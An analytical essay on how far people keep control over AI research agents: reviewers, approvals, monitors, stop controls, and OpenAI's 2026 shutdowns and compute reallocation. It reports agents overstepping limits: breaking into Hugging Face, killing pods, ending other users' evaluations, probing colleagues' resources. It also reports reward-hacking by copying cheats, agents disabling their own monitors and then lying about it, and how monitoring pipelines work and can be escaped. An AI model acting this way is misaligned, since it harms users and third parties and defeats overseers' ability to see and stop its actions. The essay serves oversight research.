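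### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 240 proposals, and for some purposes it is much better than a tired person. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units Kubernetes uses to run programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had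 agreed to.

Both tests concern harmful actions. A badly designed experiment isn't harmful in this sense, so it would pass the check. Judging whether an experiment is worth running is a different skill, and models are getting better at it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. An AI reviewer with good judgement could improve the choice of experiments, and so people's results, without giving them any more say. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would raise α and leave E unchanged.

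Bad work may also spread after it is rejected if other agents can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

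Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly every cheat they saw was labeled as rejected. One explanation Vaid offers is that the record gave them both a working method and a sign of what the team tolerated.

Correcting a wrong decision later also had a limited effect. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted and that an audit had later reversed the decision, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Any audit done after the work enters a shared record has this weakness. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two warnings. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

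A lab could hide rejected work from its agents, but Ning and colleagues' agents found far fewer improvements when they couldn't read about earlier trials. As a compromise, the lab could record that an attempt failed and why, but remove its code. Nobody seems to have tested this on research agents.

Vaid's results come from short programming problems, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat himself. The results also depend heavily on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In a lab, the closest equivalent to such a cheat would be a training trick that raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. If one agent's trick gets into the shared record, the AI reviewer may have to catch it again in every later experiment that copies it.

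### The case that people keep control

Nobody ever approved every job on a large cluster. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of the 7,200 daily jobs on Meta's larger research cluster would have taken 300 full-time reviewers. Chen and Pachocki's reviews at OpenAI covered whole projects, not individual experiments. If reviewing projects counted as control when people wrote the jobs, there is no obvious reason it shouldn't when agents write them.

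On this view, people control research by setting its goals and budgets and approving the few large runs that use most of the GPU-hours. OpenAI says its people still make the main decisions, including whether to pause or deploy a system. The number of these decisions does not grow just because agents submit more small jobs.

Agents' results are also easier to check than a colleague's hunch. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the manager can verify at no cost, from soft information, which she can treat only as a suggestion. An experiment with saved code and logs is close to hard information. A manager who doubts a result from a 20-GPU-hour job can have it rerun for about $70 at the price in the Athanor campaign.

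People may also be using their attention better. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often than beginners did, but also interrupted them more often. Someone who ignores routine requests and steps in when the work goes wrong may have more control than someone who clicks "approve" 240 times.

This is a strong case for control over budgets and GPU-hours but a weaker one for control over ideas, because it relies on the assumption that the people who approve a large run had a reasonable set of alternatives to consider.

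### The case that control erodes

Suppose a team's agents test 400 ideas over a quarter, with one 20-GPU-hour job each, and present the best five to a manager with scores and a summary. She studies all five carefully, picks one and approves a run of 200,000 GPU-hours. She has personally approved 96% of the GPU-hours, but she never saw the 395 ideas that the agents eliminated.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) concludes from Aghion and Tirole's work that an AI system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. In the model's terms, the manager's E is close to 1 for the shortlist and close to 0 for the options that could have been on it but weren't. Rechecking the five results wouldn't help, because they could all be correct.

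Human researchers also filter ideas before their managers see them, but several hundred people have different tastes, and some keep working on an idea after everyone else has given up. Copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes. If Prime Intellect's first experiment had ended after one phase, a manager reading the results would have had no reason to ask about SOAP, the optimiser the agents had dropped too soon.

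People may also lose influence because the lab no longer needs their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large social systems serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thinking, and that people lose the influence this gives them as machines replace them, even if their formal rights stay the same. The paper is about economies, states and cultures, but notes that similar arguments could apply to research.

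Lab leaders have depended on researchers to run experiments. A researcher who thought a project was a mistake could argue, work on it half-heartedly or use some spare GPUs to test her own idea. If leaders can get experiments from agents, they no longer need to persuade researchers to run them, and fewer people can notice a neglected idea. Leaders might keep all of their control, or even gain some, while hundreds of researchers lose theirs, leaving far fewer people to decide which experiments to run.

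Research doesn't necessarily get worse as people lose control over it. The agents' five ideas might be better than the five people would have chosen, and a researcher can use an agent to test an idea she would never have had time to try. The argument is about who determined the outcome, and it holds only if different people, looking at the same possibilities, would have approved something else.

### What would tell the two cases apart

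In both cases, agents choose most small experiments and people approve the large ones. To tell the cases apart, a lab would need to look at what happens between those two stages.

A lab could begin by counting how often people overturn an agent's ranking. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as a measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect to be refused. An AI agent that has learned a manager's preferences could also avoid such proposals. Very different situations can also produce similar rates. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager overturns a recommendation when she is informed (probability E) and disagrees (probability 1 − α), so the rate is E(1 − α). She overturns 8% of recommendations if she is well informed and the agent's choices usually suit her (E = 0.8, α = 0.9), and 7% if she is poorly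 informed and they usually don't (E = 0.1, α = 0.3).

The lab has to measure how much those two managers know to tell them apart. It could mix a few deliberately poor proposals into the shortlist, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and see whether anyone objects. It could also ask managers to rank the proposals before they see the agent's ranking. Chan and colleagues propose a tougher test called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI to subvert the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its normal oversight catches the attempt.

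Testing rejected ideas would be even more informative. Suppose the team with 500 GPUs set aside 5% of its quarterly compute, or 54,600 GPU-hours. That would be enough for about 190 ablations of the size Hugging Face uses, on ideas drawn at random from those the agents had dropped. If almost none of them did better than the ideas on the shortlist, the agents' filtering would have removed little of value. If one in ten did, the manager would have been choosing from a poor list, however carefully she read it. The test takes a lot of compute, and it can't find ideas that the agents never thought of. For those, the lab would need to record who proposed each experiment and count how many large runs began with a person's idea.

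A manager can also use her veto to get information. In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, some projects would harm her and she doesn't know which, so she approves a recommendation only after the subordinate shows her evidence that rules those projects out. A lab could similarly refuse to start a large run until the agent shows its results for the strongest ideas it rejected.

Chan and colleagues suggest grouping AI-generated work by how much oversight it received and comparing the groups' defect rates. If reviewed experiments have as many defects as unreviewed ones, the reviewers probably aren't finding much, unless the lab sends them the riskiest work.

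*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, approval risks becoming "ceremonial". The easiest way for a lab to check may be to count from its records how often a manager asked for another experiment before approving a large run, and how often the result changed her decision.

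## Watching, stopping and restricting agents' jobs

After an agent has submitted a job, people can also cancel it, freeze the account it came from, or shut down a service it needs. OpenAI did several of these things in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the company's own research infrastructure and another company's systems. OpenAI later published figures on where the GPUs went when it restricted one of its models.

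### Who can stop what

The broader controls need more authority, and they stop more work that had nothing to do with the problem. Arrangements differ between labs, but a typical division would look like this:

| Control | Who can use it | What work is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alert | Whoever receives it | None, because the jobs continue |
| Pausing an agent's session | Its user, on-call staff or an automatic monitor | The agent's time |
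| Cancelling a job | The job's owner or an administrator | Everything since the job last saved its progress |
| Freezing an account | An administrator | New submissions, and running jobs if someone also cancels them |
| Shutting down a service | The team that runs it, or security staff | Every job that depends on the service |
| Barring a model from a class of work | Senior research or safety staff | All such work with that model until they lift the bar |

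A usage alert helps only if someone reads it in time to act. Suppose the researcher with the forty overnight jobs asks for an alert at 400 GPU-hours. If all forty start together on 320 GPUs, the alert arrives after an hour and a quarter, when every job is halfway through. She can save up to 400 GPU-hours by stopping them immediately, but if she doesn't see the alert until morning, they will already have finished.

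Stopping an agent doesn't stop its jobs. The agent in *The Agentic Researcher* was idle while its six training runs continued, so pausing it then would have freed no GPUs. Cancelling the jobs frees the GPUs, but the agent can submit more, and it might resubmit the same job if it mistakes the cancellation for a crash. It is safest to freeze the agent's account first and then cancel its jobs. If the agent works under its user's account, as agents do on Harvard's cluster, freezing the account stops the user too.

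The computing wasted by cancelling a job depends mostly on the job's size. If jobs save their progress every hour, then on average cancelling one of the overnight jobs wastes 4 GPU-hours, while cancelling a training run on 10,000 GPUs wastes 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $17,000 at the price in the Athanor campaign. Someone who gets an alert about a large run therefore has a reason to hope it is a false alarm.

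### From an alert to a stop

No one can watch thousands of jobs by eye, so most stops begin with software that flags something. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company set up that summer:

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which look at the agent's actions, any reasoning it wrote down, and the whole sequence of events.
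3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A stop can therefore come an hour after the first sign of trouble. Prime Intellect's runs took 15 to 20 minutes, so an agent like theirs could finish three or four in a row in that time.

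The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If 1,000 GPUs are generating attempts for an RL run, monitoring them takes the equivalent of about 200 more, which could otherwise run experiments.

The last step makes stopping the default, whereas earlier that summer the default had been to continue. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on June 27 about unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using a shared software service to leave each other messages. The on-call staff had the power to stop the evaluation and enough information to be suspicious, but they advised that it didn't need to stop. Under the later rule, if the alert had counted as one of the most serious, they would have needed to show that it was false to keep the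 evaluation running.

Some warnings never reached the people who could act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after studying the incident, and the system might do less well with an unfamiliar one.

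OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually on fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. These would be faster than waiting for a person to wake up. Software would determine when a case met the rules that people had written.

### OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026

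OpenAI's first fix was too narrow. On July 5 it took the compromised software service offline, and two days later it restarted cybersecurity evaluations with some added protections. By July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet. Over the next few days, some of them broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the evaluation's questions.

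A new alert on July 19 led to much broader action. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation's active runs that day, and by July 20 it had blocked anyone from launching the evaluation again. Also on July 20, it shut down the container service used for training, which gives models isolated computers for running code. Much RL training depends on this service, so the shutdown halted runs unrelated to the incident. OpenAI restored the service with heavy restrictions, and RL computing fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new limits.

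A ban on a model works only if the lab knows about every copy and can tell which jobs use it. OpenAI recorded all work with the family of research models behind most of the activity as shut down by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped training and inference for the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found another version from the same family still in light use and shut that down too.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as a pause in some aspects of training, and other research continued. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted it on August 28 but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs.

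The restart gave people more say over what ran than the shutdown had. Normally a job runs unless someone objects, but after July 20 many kinds of work stayed off until someone had checked that they could safely resume. OpenAI used this to set priorities, for example by moving safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first. But these decisions covered broad types of work, and one type can include thousands of experiments. The extra control also lasts only until the backlog of work waiting for approval is cleared.

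### Where the GPUs went in August

On August 7 OpenAI restricted Astra, a model it was still developing, after tests over the previous few days showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. In its safety framework, that roughly means a model could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The framework already required these safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

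A month later, OpenAI published how its GPU allocation changed in the week after the restriction. In the RL workloads it analysed, allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, but these three percentages are enough to work out Astra's share. If Astra had a fraction *a* of the GPUs beforehand, the other models had 1 − *a*, and:

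0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

This gives *a* ≈ 0.255, so Astra had about a quarter of the analysed allocation. For every 1,000 GPUs in these workloads, the change looked like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The total therefore fell by only about 2%. This result doesn't depend much on the rounded 85% offset. If the true offset were between 80% and 90%, Astra's share would have been 24% to 27% and the total would have fallen by 1.4% to 3.2%.

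A quarter probably wasn't Astra's normal share. The July restrictions had already reduced its allocation, which is why OpenAI calls the August drop "a further" one, and most of the Astra computing between July 20 and August 6 went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. The figures also leave out pretraining and anything else outside the analysed workloads.

It is also unclear how much of the rise in other models' allocation the restriction caused. Some of those models' work was recovering from the July shutdown and might have grown that week anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and fits anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the GPUs. But substitution is expected on a busy cluster, because the scheduler assigns freed GPUs to other jobs without anyone having to choose the replacement.

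OpenAI's leaders thus had a lot of control over Astra, since they could cut a whole class of work by more than half within a week. They had much less control over how much RL the company did in total. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) makes a similar point about the industry, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither company was stopping.

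The figures also don't show who chose the replacement experiments. Agents probably submitted some of them, because by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using about three agent-workdays for each of their own workdays.

### Steering the freed computing

IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants governments and companies to plan in advance where such computing should go. Its 2026 proposal responds to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP considers the word vague and gives it a specific meaning. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing and staff from that research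 to one of two other uses:

- spreading existing AI more widely, by serving models to customers and building new applications
- making further automation safer, through research on the models themselves or on society's defences against them

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would draft guidelines, including plans for moving researchers and computing while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP wants a plan ready before it is needed, and doesn't argue that automation has gone far enough to put this into effect.

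In the August example, RL on other models grew by 128 GPUs for every 151 that Astra lost. Under a plan like IFP's, those 128 GPUs might have gone to customers or to safety research instead. A lab could do some of this with its scheduler alone. When it pauses a class of work, it could transfer that work's quota to a queue for safety evaluations and stop other queues from borrowing it. Some of the GPUs might then sit idle, because a safety team that had 100 GPUs last week may not have good experiments ready for 250.

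Computing moved away from risky research can still help it. Kevin Scott pointed out that serving customers helps pay for OpenAI's research GPUs. The research agents also run on inference, so a rule that merely favoured inference over training could give them more computing. Safety research has a milder version of this problem, because an agent that follows instructions more reliably is safer but also better at research.

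Companies would also have an incentive to relabel existing work as safety research, a weakness the plan shares with Altman's 2024 commitment. The people who know most about a particular RL run would be the ones who want it to continue.

IFP itself raises several objections. Slowing AI research could delay new medicines and economic growth, though IFP thinks paced AI research might still move much faster than research does today. A company or country that ignored the thresholds could gain on those that respected them, and rules enforced only in the United States might disadvantage its companies against Chinese ones. IFP therefore wants investment in technology to verify what other countries' data centres are doing. It also warns against creating a regulator that others could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

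Leakage looks hardest to fix for the half of the plan that favours wider use of AI. Reserving GPUs for safety research is easier to defend, because a lab can name the projects and an outside evaluator can check that they got the computing. Even then, agents might choose most of the experiments within those projects.

IFP's disclosure recommendations would help answer that question. IFP wants companies to publish how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed compared with experiments that people designed, but it doesn't want the law to require this. It also notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident.

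### Error, overreach and evasion

Agents can use some of these controls too. They cancelled about a tenth of their own jobs on the Harvard cluster. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model used a method that ended all similar evaluations for every user, which Anthropic calls reckless.

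OpenAI designed a different model to work alone for very long periods. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access after the model repeatedly got round restrictions. It then added a monitor that can pause a session and leave the user to decide whether the work should continue. When OpenAI reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before but still missed some cases. In one, a resource the model had been using disappeared, and the model began exploring its user's other computing resources. It also tried and failed to get into some of other employees' resources. OpenAI saw no good reason for this behaviour, but rated it as low in severity and restored limited access to the model.

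The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed on October 20. In one, an agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. In the other, an agent removed its monitor and then told the programmer that it hadn't.

An agent makes an error when it unknowingly does something its user wouldn't want. It overreaches when it knowingly goes beyond its task, and it evades when it tries to avoid being noticed or stopped. The Mythos case could be a careless error, but the warnings bring it close to overreach. Trying to enter colleagues' machines looks like overreach.

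The October cases are harder to classify. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. That suggests overreach, but the false denial looks more like evasion. OpenAI says the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence and that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

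METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR compiled the list before the October cases, in which agents did weaken the monitoring.

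Narrow permissions prevent many errors and some overreach. If the early Mythos model had been able to cancel only the researcher's own jobs, it couldn't have ended anyone else's evaluations. To guard against evasion, a lab needs monitors and logs that the agent has no permission to change, because people can't stop activity that the monitoring no longer reports.

### A veto over what people notice

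A stop button lets people veto only the work they notice. OpenAI's experience suggests that the button is powerful once people decide to use it, but in May and June nobody with the authority to stop the agents saw a reason to. Problems may also become harder to notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra-class models could escape the company's monitors in tests, mostly when told to try, although they were less likely overall than an earlier model to break security rules.

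The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for taking the long-running model offline, but argues that its fixes mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its motive for making them. A more capable model would then keep looking for ways past each new safeguard. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, but Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the real problem.

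Even with a perfect monitor, agents would still choose most experiments. Suppose agents submit 240 jobs a day, the monitor flags two, and people stop both. Those people have vetoed less than 1% of the jobs and had no part in choosing the other 238. OpenAI's monitors look for things like data theft, sabotage and attempts to defeat safeguards. They don't flag unneeded experiments, like many of those that Opus 5.5 ran in ComputeWise, or good ideas that no agent has tried.

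Stopping an agent also can't take back results that others have already seen. OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to lower the learning rate in the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Prime Intellect's agents also entered. It was told to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but it got round its restrictions and also submitted them to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it. A series of later records built on the method, including one by Prime Intellect's Claude agent, which credited OpenAI's submission. OpenAI's agent therefore influenced which experiments ran on another company's cluster.
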